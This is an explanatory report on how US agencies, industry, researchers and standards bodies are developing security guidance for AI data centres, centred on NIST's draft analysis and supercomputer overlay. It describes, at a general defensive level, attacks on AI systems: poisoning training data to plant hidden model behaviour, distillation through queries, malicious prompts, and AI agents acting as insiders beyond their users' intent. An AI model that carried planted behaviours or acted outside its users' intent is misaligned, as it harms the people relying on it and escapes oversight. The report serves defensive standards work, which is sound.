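# Coordinating AI infrastructure security across government, industry, researchers and standards bodies

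## What is AI infrastructure, and who has a part in securing it?

AI infrastructure is the equipment, software and information that organisations use to train and run AI systems. It includes accelerators (chips designed for the arithmetic AI needs), servers, networks, storage, buildings with their power and cooling, code, data, and the files that hold finished models. Most of it sits in AI data centres. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes these centres in *Securing AI Data Center* as "the computing infrastructures that enable AI training, inference, and applications". Inference means running a finished model to get answers from it.

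Responsibility for securing AI infrastructure is divided among many organisations. An AI developer often rents servers from a cloud provider, which buys accelerators from a chip maker and may lease the building from a fourth company. All four are implementers, organisations that build, host or operate AI infrastructure. The government agencies that know most about foreign hackers run little of this infrastructure themselves. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that tried to bring some of these organisations together. According to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a congressional hearing, the plan calls on NIST, the defence department, the intelligence agencies and others to create technical standards for high-security data centres, so that sensitive government AI work can survive attack by another state.

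### One model, from raw data to answers

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) describes the route a company's data would take through a data centre if the company trained a new language model. The paper is a NIST draft that was open for comment from July to September 2026.

The company first gathers raw material, such as text, video and audio. It usually keeps this in object storage, a cheap system that holds each item as a labelled unit and only lets users put items in and get them out. Software then converts the material into tokens, the small pieces that a model learns from. Good data is expensive to collect, so a thief might want a copy. A saboteur might instead teach the model a hidden behaviour by slipping chosen documents into the collection, which is too large for anyone to read through.

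The next part is the training code, most of which the company did not write. Nvidia's CUDA or AMD's ROCm lets programs use the accelerators, libraries such as PyTorch supply the building blocks of the model, and a scheduler such as Slurm or Kubernetes assigns work to the machines. Malicious code added to any of these would run with whatever access the training job has.

Training can occupy tens of thousands of accelerators at once. Each one processes part of the data, calculates corrections to the model, and exchanges them with the others over very fast links, one kind within a rack and another between racks. The training data, the corrections and the model itself sit in high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers package right beside the accelerator. Encrypting the disks does not protect the copy in that memory. The software also saves frequent checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model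 so far, so that a crash does not force the company to start over. Checkpoints also need protection, because a late one is a nearly complete copy of the model.

Training produces model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies them and has enough accelerators can run the model without having paid for the data, the staff or the training. This is why weights get attention in nearly every discussion of AI security.

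Once the model is in service, user requests arrive through an AI gateway, a server that filters them, limits how many each customer can send, and passes them to a machine with a copy of the weights. That machine often has to load the weights from memory again for each token of the answer. The weights of a popular model are therefore in use on many machines all day, so keeping them offline is impractical. The model may also look up a customer's documents before answering. Guo and Tomlinson point out that operators often have to log requests and responses for security and auditing. Those logs are another target for theft.

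All this concerns only the computing environment, and good software offers little protection against a bribed technician. Guo and Tomlinson accept that a complete defence has to include the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff, but they leave these to a companion effort.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers sort possible harms into three categories, which Congress also wrote into US information-security law. One is confidentiality, which the law defines as "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure" (text from OpenJurist). A spy who copies model weights breaches confidentiality, and so does a flaw that shows one user another user's requests.

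Integrity means "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". Planting documents in the training data breaches integrity, and so does replacing the finished weights file with an altered one.

Availability means "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information". An attacker who keeps crashing machines during a training run is attacking availability, and might go unnoticed for a while because the crashes could look a lot like ordinary hardware failures. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware at this scale fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failed machine can set off a cascade that halts a run of several weeks.

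Not every system needs all three equally. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so those weights have no confidentiality to protect. Users still need integrity, because a tampered copy can look just like the real one.

### The parties outside government

AI developers know which jobs need which data, what normal traffic looks like, and how much slowdown a security measure can cause before engineers start working around it. Chip makers and hosts control the hardware, so a developer that rents its servers cannot redesign the chip or decide who has keys to the building. Researchers at universities, national laboratories and institutes find flaws that the makers missed. Standards bodies, such as ISO/IEC internationally and ETSI in Europe, have an established but slow procedure of drafts, comments and votes through which competitors can agree on a text. All of these groups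 lack threat intelligence, meaning knowledge of what foreign hackers are after and how they work. Intelligence agencies have the most of it and keep much of it classified.

Several of these parties were on the programme of a virtual workshop on data-centre security in July 2026. The agenda (NIST, 2026) lists speakers from Amazon's cloud business AWS, the server maker HPE, the research institute RAND and NIST itself. Lisa Thiergart, representing the SL5 Task Force, presented an overlay, a type of security document explained below, for data centres that have to withstand hostile states. The task force is named after the highest level on RAND's five-level scale of protection.

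### The US agencies

Separate rules govern national security systems, so which agency is in charge depends on whether a computer counts as one. NIST's glossary entry *national security system* takes its definition from section 3552 of title 44 of the US Code. It covers systems that an agency or its contractor uses for intelligence, cryptologic work related to national security, commanding forces, operating as part of a weapon, or something else critical to a military or intelligence mission. It also covers systems that hold classified information. NIST's fuller wording excludes routine business applications, such as payroll and logistics, from the mission-critical category. A contractor's servers can therefore be a national security system if they run a model that analyses intercepted messages, but normally not if the same model only drafts personnel letters for the army.

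NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, writes security standards and guidelines for ordinary federal systems, and many private companies also use them. It houses a smaller centre for AI. According to the House Science Committee, the Biden administration established the centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

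In an executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, President Trump told federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so official US names now use it. The new term refers to the same technology. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order borrows the existing legal definition of AI and that several agencies still use both terms.

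The centre does much the same work under its new name. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and research on commercial AI. It leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security, makes voluntary agreements with developers, and helps industry write voluntary standards.

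The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign communications, which gives it intelligence on threats that companies cannot gather themselves. It also has authority over the protection of national security systems. On 28 September 2023 its then director, General Paul Nakasone, announced an AI Security Center to consolidate the agency's work on AI security. *NSA AI Security Center* (Schneier) quotes a news report that the announcement came just after an NSA study identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge. *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* (Clark, 2023) gives the centre's remit as best practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks for national security systems and for the defence industrial base, the companies that supply the military. Nakasone named industry, national laboratories, universities and "select foreign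 partners" as collaborators. In remarks reported by MeriTalk, he also promised that the centre would help companies understand the threats to their intellectual property.

By October 2026 the unit had become the Super Intelligence Security Center, and its remit was largely unchanged. The NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page still describes the job as protecting these systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", which is close to Nakasone's wording from 2023. Learning the wrong thing is a failure of integrity, and revealing it is a failure of confidentiality. "Doing" extends beyond the classic definitions, because a model can misbehave even when nobody has stolen or altered anything.

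The centre is part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with private companies, but its place there is uncertain. In *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, Matishak (2026) reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that the NSA was replacing its directorates with five new centres, one of them for AI, and that the future of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center was still unclear. Companies with contacts there may have to build new ones elsewhere.

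The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and private operators defend their networks. In October 2026, it joined the NSA centre, CAISSI and others in issuing ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act outside their users' intent (NSA, 2026). The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) has members from across the US government and sets security policy for national security systems.

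### Which documents bind whom

These bodies produce many documents that look alike but differ greatly in how binding they are. The basic unit in most of them is a control, which is a single security requirement, such as a rule that two people must approve any copying of model weights.

If Congress wrote that control into a law, every company the law covered would have to comply or face a penalty. If the defence department wrote it into a contract, it would bind only the contractor, which could lose the contract for ignoring it. ISO/IEC could publish it in a formal standard after its members had voted. Companies could then choose whether to follow the standard, unless a law or a contract required it, though customers might ask for a certificate. A guideline is advice from an agency, and private companies can ignore it without legal penalty. A code of practice sets out the conduct that a government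 or an industry group expects. It is usually voluntary too, and companies may sign up to it or simply say that they follow it. Regulators sometimes accept compliance with a code as evidence that a company has met a legal duty.

An overlay is harder to classify. Most US government security requirements are based on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. From it, Ross and Pillitteri drew up three baselines, which are standard selections of controls for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact. An overlay adds, removes or adjusts controls for one kind of system, and by NIST's definition the result can be stricter or looser than the baseline. NIST's overlay for supercomputers, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, starts from the moderate baseline and, by NIST's count, tailors 60 controls. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025) wrote it as a group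 from NIST, NASA, the defence department's supercomputing programme, several national laboratories and universities, so people who run such machines helped write it. Their involvement serves part of an overlay's purpose, since NIST's *Overlay Overview* recommends overlays as a way to build consensus among people with the same kind of system.

Whether an overlay is mandatory depends on who adopts it. Companies can choose whether to use NIST's draft on AI data centres, and NIST's guidelines do not apply to national security systems unless the officials in charge of those systems approve. By contrast, CNSS's *Security Control Overlays Template* (2012) "prescribes minimum standards", according to the notice on its cover, and departments may require more. An engineer could find much the same controls in a NIST overlay and a CNSS overlay, but have a choice about following only the NIST one.

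### High assurance

Even when a security requirement is binding, operators may not have met it. High assurance means strong evidence, beyond the operator's word, that a system keeps its security properties against capable attackers. RAND's Erich Devendorf expressed this idea in the title of a talk at the July workshop, "Integrity First: Receipts Not Vibes". If a skilled team spends weeks trying to steal a company's model weights and fails, that provides evidence beyond the company's own statement that only a few employees can access them, though only about the methods the team tried.

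Some of the evidence can come from the hardware. Confidential computing means processing data inside a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator cannot read. Attestation is a report, signed by the hardware, that lets a remote party check which software the machine is running. Before sending its model weights to a rented server, a developer could use attestation to check that the server is running the expected software inside a protected area, where the host's staff should be unable to read the weights.

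## Where do existing data-centre standards fall short for AI?

Data-centre operators can choose among many general security standards, but no established standard specifically covers AI data centres. At the end of their NIST draft, SP 800-239, Guo and Tomlinson note "a lack of established standards, guidelines, and best practices". They intend the draft as groundwork for future guidelines. They start with supercomputers, for which NIST already had guidance, and work out what AI changes.

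Supercomputers are a reasonable place to start because, like AI clusters, they spread one job over thousands of machines and were bought for speed. In *High-Performance Computing Security* (SP 800-223), Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024) warn that users may value security only if it does not noticeably slow their work. They divide a supercomputer into four zones (access, computing, storage and management) because each has its own job and its own weaknesses. Guo and Tomlinson keep the same four zones.

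### What AI changes in each zone

The access zone is where users log in and move data in and out. In a supercomputer, it is the only zone with a direct connection to outside networks, and everyone who enters has an account for a known project. An AI data centre that offers a public service also takes requests from strangers through its AI gateway. Ordinary gateways check whether a user may call a certain function or open a certain record. These checks work badly for a language model because a prompt is free text, and a single permitted function ("answer this") covers almost anything a user might ask for. Guo and Tomlinson therefore want software that examines prompts before the model receives them.

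In the computing zone, which contains the processors, supercomputers let one machine read and write another's memory directly, because going through the operating system each time would be slow. This traffic may bypass the kernel, the core of the operating system, and its protections. AI data centres use the same shortcut when accelerators exchange their corrections to a model. According to the Telecommunications Industry Association's article *Securing AI Data Centers with Integrated Standards*, older data centres typically carried 10 to 40 gigabits per second, while AI clusters need links of 100 or more. A firewall that inspected every packet at that speed would delay training.

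The storage zone of a supercomputer holds huge files that many machines use at once. Those machines' operating systems control access to the files, so a rogue machine that connects to the storage can read and change everything. AI data centres add object storage for raw data and databases that a model searches while it answers. They also take in more data from outside, sometimes as a live stream, and share more data with other systems.

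Administrators run the whole system from the management zone. Depending on the setup, someone with full administrator rights on one computing machine may also have them on all the others, so a break-in on one can spread to the rest. For AI, Guo and Tomlinson say the zone's staff must also watch prompts for attacks, track who opens which data and models, and keep records for regulators.

### Fourteen threats

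Guo and Tomlinson list fourteen threats and challenges in no obvious order. They are easier to follow if sorted by where the trouble starts:

| Where the trouble starts | Threats and challenges in the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Inside the hardware | Firmware; accelerator vulnerabilities; silent data corruption |
| Between customers or sites | Virtual environments; several tenants on one system; training across several data centres |
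| In incoming requests | Malicious prompts; denial of service |
| With suppliers, data and staff | Supply chain; data quality and provenance; insiders |
| In size and speed of change | Scale; compliance and logging; new kinds of attack, including attacks that use AI |

Hardware threats are the hardest to detect. Servers in these data centres have a small second computer on the motherboard, called the baseboard management controller. It runs independently of the main operating system, so administrators can use it to restart a crashed server or update it remotely. An attacker who takes over the controller can change how the server starts and install altered firmware, the software stored in a component's own chips. Security tools that run inside the operating system are unlikely to detect this, because they load after the firmware and depend on it.

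The firmware that starts a server can sit in a flash-memory chip on the motherboard, so malicious code there survives reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk. Guo and Tomlinson describe two ways to plant such code, either through the management controller or by renting an entire physical server, which gives the customer full access to it. A spy could in principle rent a server, alter its firmware, return it, and wait for an AI developer to be the next customer. Garland (2026), in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, reports that the security company Eclypsium, which sells protection against this kind of attack, worked with Nvidia to demonstrate how compromised infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without traditional security controls detecting it.

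Accelerators have weaknesses of their own. If nobody clears an accelerator's memory when a job ends, the next customer's program may be able to read what is left, such as part of a prompt or a model. Attackers can also corrupt data in that memory by repeatedly reading the same row of cells, which can disturb neighbouring cells and flip a 0 to a 1. This attack is known as Rowhammer. Guo and Tomlinson cite Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), who used it on graphics chips to tamper with machine-learning models and make them much less accurate.

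Silent data corruption occurs when a defective chip gets a calculation wrong and reports no error, even with no attacker involved. Many such chips pass the manufacturer's tests. During training, the wrong number can spread when accelerators exchange corrections. The result may look like mild sabotage, which could make real sabotage harder to recognise. The simplest check is to run every calculation on two chips and compare the results, but that takes twice the hardware. Google instead combines software checks, screening of suspect hardware and some redundancy.

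Sharing hardware creates other problems. Operators often divide an accelerator among several customers to keep it in use, and they separate the customers with software such as virtual machines and containers. A malicious customer might break out of this software and reach the machine underneath. Even without breaking out, it might infer another customer's secrets from side effects, such as how long operations take. A customer can also harm others by using up the memory or network capacity they need.

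Some training runs now span several data centres because one site cannot supply enough power and cooling. Microsoft, for example, connects sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta with dedicated fibre-optic cables. Such links carry traffic that would once have stayed inside one building, and an attacker can try to intercept or alter it anywhere along the route, far from any guards.

Attackers can use requests to a model for theft as well as disruption. In a distillation attack, someone sends a model many questions, saves the answers, and uses the pairs to train a smaller and cheaper model that imitates it. Securing the weights file does not prevent this, because the attacker never needs access to it. Each question may also be legitimate, so the gateway has no single request to block. Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging questions and answers and looking for suspicious patterns. That should catch one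 account that asks a million similar questions more easily than a thousand accounts that ask a thousand each. In a denial-of-service attack, an attacker can send enough prompts that require unusually heavy computation to slow the service for everyone.

Attackers can reach many victims at once by compromising a supplier. In the last week of December 2022, a malicious package called torchtriton got into test builds of PyTorch, so developers who installed those builds could end up with malware. In 2024, a criminal group called NullBulge poisoned code repositories on GitHub and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Few developers have the resources to build everything themselves, and many start from models and datasets published by strangers. Guo and Tomlinson also warn about employees and contractors who abuse their access, and they count AI agents as potential insiders because agents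 can act with the same permissions as staff.

Several of the remaining items are closer to difficulties than to threats. Operators that handle medical or personal data, for instance, may have to show that a model has not memorised any of it, which is hard to do for a system whose inner workings are so opaque. The evidence is also uneven. To support the point that attackers are getting faster, the draft cites a fall of "more than 1,000" since 2018 in the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use in an attack, but it gives no unit, so a reader cannot tell whether that means days, hours or a factor.

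### The Trust Dilemma

Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma", a term from Nvidia's documentation. Suppose a hospital uses an AI developer's model on a cloud provider's servers. The hospital wants to keep its patients' records secret from both companies. The developer wants to keep its weights secret from the hospital and the cloud provider, and to be sure nobody tampers with them. The cloud provider has to run software and data from the other two, any of which might contain an attack on its machines.

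These wishes conflict because the cloud provider could protect itself best by inspecting everything its customers run, but its staff could then read the records and copy the weights. Confidential computing would prevent this access, which suits the hospital and the developer, but it would also stop the provider from looking for malicious code inside the protected area. The draft recommends both confidential computing and close monitoring, including monitoring of prompts and responses, but gives no worked example of how an operator could do both for the same customer. The developer could filter prompts inside the protected area and pass only warnings to the cloud provider, but the provider would then have to trust the developer's filter.

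### How an overlay adapts one control

NIST's supercomputer overlay, SP 800-234, contains requirements that an engineer can audit a data centre against, which is not possible with a list of threats. The problem of leftover data in accelerators is a good example of how NIST arrived at these requirements.

The relevant control in the SP 800-53 catalogue, SC-4, requires organisations to prevent information from passing between users through shared resources such as memory, disks and processor caches, according to a summary by the security company UpGuard (*SC-4*). The control applies to almost any shared computer. An administrator with little experience of accelerators might clear the ordinary memory, consider the control satisfied, and leave a customer's data in the accelerators.

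In their draft of May 2025, Guo and colleagues added one control to the 287 in NIST's moderate baseline, then considered whether each needed extra guidance for supercomputers, either for the whole system or for a single zone. They kept the SC-4 requirement and added one sentence, for the computing zone only, which says that a machine with accelerators should clear a user's data from them before assigning them to the next user. They left 228 of the 288 controls unchanged and tailored the other 60. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) published the final version in May 2026, with the same number of tailored controls.

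An auditor can test the added sentence by writing a recognisable pattern into an accelerator's memory, ending the job, starting another from a different account, and looking for the pattern. Operators have several ways to pass this test. The 2024 supercomputer guide suggests resetting accelerators between jobs, rebooting machines, and working with vendors on better ways to wipe them.

Other changes loosen a requirement. The baseline calls for encryption of data in transit, but Guo and colleagues accept that this may not be feasible inside a supercomputer, so they allow a substitute, such as a private network that outside traffic cannot reach. They also wrote a different account management rule for each zone. For example, only administrators may enter the management zone, while ordinary users may enter the computing zone but use only the machines that the scheduler has assigned to them.

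Guo and Tomlinson plan to build on this overlay for AI, and some of its allowances will need to be reviewed. In the 2025 draft, the advice on backups includes the remark that intermediate results often have "little innate value". That is fair for many physics simulations, where the scientists want the final answer, but in AI training the intermediate results include checkpoints, which are valuable to an attacker.

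The priorities for logging have a similar problem. Guo and colleagues put the computing and storage zones last, because thousands of machines can produce more log entries than anyone can store. But an AI company keeps its training data and weights in those two zones. In the newer AI draft, Guo and Tomlinson want automatic logging wherever anything touches the data, and custody records that track the data from its arrival to its influence on the weights. Future guidelines cannot follow both recommendations unless engineers find a way to log that needs much less storage.

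The integrity checks in the supercomputer overlay cover system software and firmware but exclude information that users manage themselves. On an AI system, that exclusion could apply to the whole training set and the model.

The sentence about clearing accelerators is useful, but it assumes that one user finishes before the next begins. Wiping an accelerator between jobs will not isolate two customers who share it at the same time. Guo and colleagues recognised the general problem and suggested that multi-tenant systems may need their own overlay.

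### A second comparison, from a think tank

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), published by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation five months before NIST's AI draft, starts from general security standards instead of supercomputers. It surveys widely used standards and looks for where their assumptions fail in AI training. The survey includes NIST's SP 800-53, Cybersecurity Framework, AI Risk Management Framework, and SP 800-171, which protects sensitive unclassified information on contractors' systems. It also covers the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, the SOC 2 audits that many cloud companies undergo, and the control lists of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

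The foundation's main finding is that the designers of these standards did not have AI training in mind. The foundation considers many of the standards' controls essential, but it found six areas where AI developers have to improvise.

One gap concerns the direction of traffic. A traditional data centre has its strongest defences at the edge, where traffic enters and leaves. In a training cluster, most traffic runs between accelerators and never reaches the edge, and the accelerator network has no obvious place for a device to inspect it. This also leaves a gap in detection. Monitoring tools that work in an office network may be too slow for a cluster, and an operator that does find an intruder must choose between leaving the affected machines connected and disconnecting them, which could stop the whole training run.

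Checkpoints are another gap. Existing standards have plenty of rules for backups, but a checkpoint is a backup that a thief could use as a working product. The foundation is also worried about the systems that manage the cluster, since an intruder there can reach everything else. It has a further concern about the small number of companies that make AI hardware, because a buyer with one realistic supplier has little power to insist on better firmware. Finally, electronic equipment gives off faint signals from which a well-equipped spy nearby may recover information. Outside classified sites, data-centre standards seldom require enough protection against this.

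Until a dedicated standard is written, the foundation recommends overlays that start from NIST's high-impact baseline and document where AI hardware needs a substitute for the usual control. A NIST overlay for AI modelled on the supercomputer overlay would start from the moderate baseline, which has fewer requirements than the foundation wants. The foundation also recommends that operators treat checkpoint storage as one of their most sensitive systems, isolate the management network, and write response plans for events such as stolen weights or a poisoned checkpoint.

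The analysis covers only data centres with a single owner, a single tenant and one purpose, training frontier models. The Trust Dilemma hardly arises there. The foundation deliberately excluded the problems of companies that rent part of a shared cluster or mainly serve finished models to customers. The finding also comes from a survey of standards, so it is good evidence that they fit AI training poorly, but it cannot show how often attackers have got in as a result.

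### What the NIST draft leaves out

Guo and Tomlinson leave everything outside the computing environment to a companion project, so their draft is uneven in places. It lists supply-chain attacks and insiders as threats but gives no advice on how to vet suppliers or employees. They mention that an attacker could shut down a data centre through its power or cooling, then refer the reader to the companion project.

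The Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA) maintains ANSI/TIA-942, a standard for data-centre facilities, and argues that its standards can support defensible AI infrastructure. TIA describes the standard's main focus as power, cooling and cabling, although it also covers physical security. Data centres get a rating from 1 to 4. At level 3, staff can repair any single part of the power, cooling or cabling without interrupting service, and at level 4 the backups take over automatically. A high rating is therefore good evidence about availability, but little evidence about whether someone could physically steal the model weights.

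New America, another think tank, proposed a wider framework in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), with six layers that include physical access and geopolitics. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* addresses AI data centres' dependence on some components made in China. The institute wants governments to map those dependencies and then move production to more trusted places. It also called for a NIST standard on AI data-centre security, developed with help from the defence and homeland-security departments.

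NIST covers attacks on the models themselves in a separate document, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026). It released a new draft in November, with comments open until 18 December. The draft classifies attacks on AI agents and possible defences, so an operator concerned about malicious prompts will need it alongside the data-centre draft.

### Which recommendations can an auditor test?

The AI draft ends with six groups of recommendations, which cover the access zone, monitoring, zero trust and trusted hardware, human approval, recovery from faults, and security by design. The draft is early, and Guo and Tomlinson say the list is not comprehensive, but some items are much closer to usable requirements than others.

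Human approval is among the most concrete of the proposed requirements. A technical mechanism would require a person's final approval for critical actions, such as putting a new model into service. An auditor can try to deploy an unapproved model and check whether the system blocks it. Recovery from faults is just as easy to check. Guo and Tomlinson describe a method in which the surviving machines redo only the lost part of a training step, without going back to a checkpoint. A tester can switch off a machine mid-step and measure how much work is lost.

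The draft's advice on hardware can also be tested. A hardware root of trust is a component that attackers should not be able to alter, and it checks each layer of software before it runs. A tester can load modified firmware onto a spare server and see whether it starts. The root of trust is also the draft's best defence against the firmware attacks described above, although this depends on the component itself being sound.

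Zero trust means assuming that an intruder is already inside and checking every request, including those from the company's own machines. It can limit how far an attacker gets from a compromised component, but whether it protects the model's weights depends on which component that is. A machine that answers customers' questions needs the weights in its memory, so an attacker who controls it may already have them. Guo and Tomlinson therefore go too far when they write that zero trust "prevents an attacker from accessing or stealing the AI model itself" if one component is compromised.

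Much of the rest is too vague to test. The access zone should have "sufficient resources" for high volumes of requests, and operators should find "the right balance" between security, privacy and performance. Security by design means considering security from the start, which is sensible, but almost any company could claim to do it. The sections on monitoring give good reasons for watching a data centre closely but set no minimum requirements for what to record, how long to keep it or how quickly to react.

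The draft sets no figure for limits on outgoing traffic, so two operators could truthfully report that they have such limits even if one allows data to leave thousands of times faster than the other. Guo and Tomlinson note that some high-security data centres can restrict how fast data enters and leaves. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte. At 100 gigabits per second, a thief could copy them out in 80 seconds. At 10 megabits per second, it would take more than nine days, which gives the defenders a fair chance to notice.

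## How do US agencies write security guidance with developers and researchers?

US agencies write AI security guidance in two main ways. NIST publishes drafts, holds workshops and invites public comment before finalizing its guidance. The NSA writes its advice with other agencies, many of them in allied countries, and normally publishes only the finished version. Developers and researchers have a clearer way to influence NIST, but several of its AI documents have taken much longer than planned. The NSA has been quicker lately, though outsiders cannot tell who shaped its advice.

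### From the AI Action Plan to a draft

The data-centre draft by Guo and Tomlinson stems from the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025. In the passage on data-centre security, quoted in ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan, Citing Standards* (2025), the White House called for new standards led by the Department of Defense, the intelligence community, the National Security Council and the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Industry would help, as would federally funded research centres where appropriate, which outside organisations run for the government. The passage does not specify which of the four leaders has the final word.

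NIST has done most of the publicly visible work, and it began with people it already knew from its supercomputer guidance. Lowell Wofford, Rickey Gregg and Erik Deumens, who co-wrote the 2024 guide, chaired sessions at the AI data-centre workshop two years later. Their involvement helps explain why the AI draft takes supercomputers as its starting point.

NIST organised the workshop with the defence department's supercomputing programme. On the workshop's web page, put up in May 2026, NIST said it wanted to "listen to the community's needs and feedback". Guo presented the analysis on the first day. The workshop ended on Thursday 23 July and the draft came out the following Monday, so the discussion can hardly have changed the draft. Participants who disagreed with the analysis had to send in comments like everyone else.

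The comment period ran for 60 days, until 25 September. Anyone could email NIST, but Guo and Tomlinson warn that all comments are subject to release under the Freedom of Information Act, so a cloud provider that knows of a weakness in its own network has good reason to leave it out. In the draft, NIST also asks for disclosure of any patents operators would have to use to follow the guidance. It may then require the owner to license them on reasonable terms. Otherwise, a company could get its own technology into a standard and overcharge everyone who followed it.

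No revised draft or reply to the comments appears to have come out since. The law firm Wiley, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), says the draft implements the plan's call for technical standards. This is generous, since Guo and Tomlinson present their analysis as groundwork for later guidelines. Both work for NIST, one in its Information Technology Laboratory and the other in its AI centre, and the draft has no author from the defence department or an intelligence agency. NIST also has no authority over national security systems, which would handle much of the sensitive government work that the plan was meant to cover.

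### Who spoke at the July workshop

The event's agenda lists a wider group of participants than the draft's two authors (NIST, 2026). Saleela Khanum Salahuddin, from the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies, gave opening remarks. Officials from the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy gave the keynotes, and staff of the defence supercomputing programme chaired several sessions.

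The chip designer Qualcomm, the network company Cisco, AWS, HPE and the security company CrowdStrike had speakers. RAND had two speakers, one of whom discussed a standard for SL3, the middle of RAND's five levels of protection. The SL5 Task Force gave two talks. Speakers from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the University of Florida described running AI services for researchers, and Tom Green of the University of Bristol spoke about applying a British government security framework to an AI supercomputer. On the first afternoon, participants could join one of four discussions, on computing, facilities, standards or supply chains.

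Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, the NSA, CISA and the formal standards bodies had no speakers, and neither did Nvidia, whose products appear throughout the draft. A small company called SMET.ai gave three of the 19 regular talks, more than any other organisation. The choice of speakers probably depended as much on who offered to speak as on who knew most.

The absence of AI developers matters because they train the largest models and know which security measures would slow them down. AWS can describe a cloud provider's problems but does not see everything its customers do in their training jobs.

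Still, the agenda lists only speakers and doesn't show whether NIST invited these companies and they declined. The workshop was online, so staff from any of them could have watched, joined a discussion or sent comments afterwards. They also have other ways to reach NIST. According to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026), the Commerce Department announced in May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would submit models to NIST's AI centre for testing.

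### What happens to comments

NIST's handling of comments is easier to follow in the Cyber AI Profile, which is further along than the data-centre work. The profile applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework is a widely used list of results that a security programme should achieve. The profile's three parts cover securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first deals directly with AI infrastructure.

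NIST published a concept paper in February 2025 and held a workshop that April. Kat Megas, who manages the programme, then expected to release the profile within six months, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Forthcoming NIST profile to address growing AI-cyber challenges* (2025). NIST took almost eight and released only a preliminary draft. The draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), was open for public comment until 30 January 2026. Most of its authors came from MITRE, a non-profit that runs federally funded research centres. By then the project's "community of interest", a mailing list and discussion group, had more than 6,500 members, according to a NIST news release.

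The comments led NIST to reconsider the priority ratings, a central feature of the draft. Megas and colleagues had given each result in the framework a priority from 1 to 3 for each of the profile's three parts. Commenters wanted clearer definitions, different terms or an extra level. The slides in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) list four options that staff presented at an online session in April 2026: define the three levels better, add a fourth, drop the priorities, or replace them with labels for how much AI changes ordinary security practice. Participants could respond aloud, in the chat or through anonymous polls.

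The choice of labels could affect what companies do. For example, one outcome in the framework is that an organisation manages the accounts and passwords of everyone and everything that uses its systems, including AI systems. In its mock-ups, NIST gives this outcome priority 1 for securing AI under the existing scheme, but labels it "Minimal" under the scheme that measures how much difference AI makes. A hurried manager could take "Minimal" to mean that accounts hardly matter.

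Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026) report in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* that participants in January raised the profile's stability over time and the need for consistent terms for AI. Stability is hard to provide because the profile will fall behind the technology if it doesn't change, but is expensive to follow if it changes every year. The summary went online in August, more than six months after the workshop.

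In May 2026 Victoria Pillitteri, who manages NIST's security engineering and risk management group, gave another expected date for the next draft, "sometime this summer". In autumn 2026 NIST's project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" and listed no draft later than the preliminary one.

### Overlays and a list of attacks

Friedman (2025) reported in *NIST to develop AI guidance based on foundational security controls publication* that responses to the profile's concept paper persuaded NIST to plan another project, an AI overlay for SP 800-53. The overlay is attractive because many organisations already use the SP 800-53 controls and would only have to adjust them for AI.

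NIST staff start with a use case, such as a company that runs a model in the cloud on its own private data. They work out which attacks the company might face, compare those risks with the existing controls, and tailor the controls to fill the gaps. NIST plans an introductory volume and four sets of controls, covering predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast), generative AI, AI development and AI agents. The set for developers matters most for AI infrastructure, because developers hold the training data and the weights.

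NIST hoped to issue a first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. Instead, it released an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay in January 2026 and accepted feedback by email, at a workshop and in a Slack channel. In May, Pillitteri promised a full draft on predictive AI that summer and one on agents by early autumn, with final versions by 2027. "This [administration's] priority is speed," Pillitteri told Nextgov/FCW, as Washington Technology reported. The project's page, renamed *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offered only the January outline at the start of December 2026. NIST has given no separate date for the developers' overlay.

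The taxonomy of attacks on AI is further along, partly because it has earlier editions, and NIST has already released the November draft for comment. The draft sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and by when they happen in a model's life cycle.

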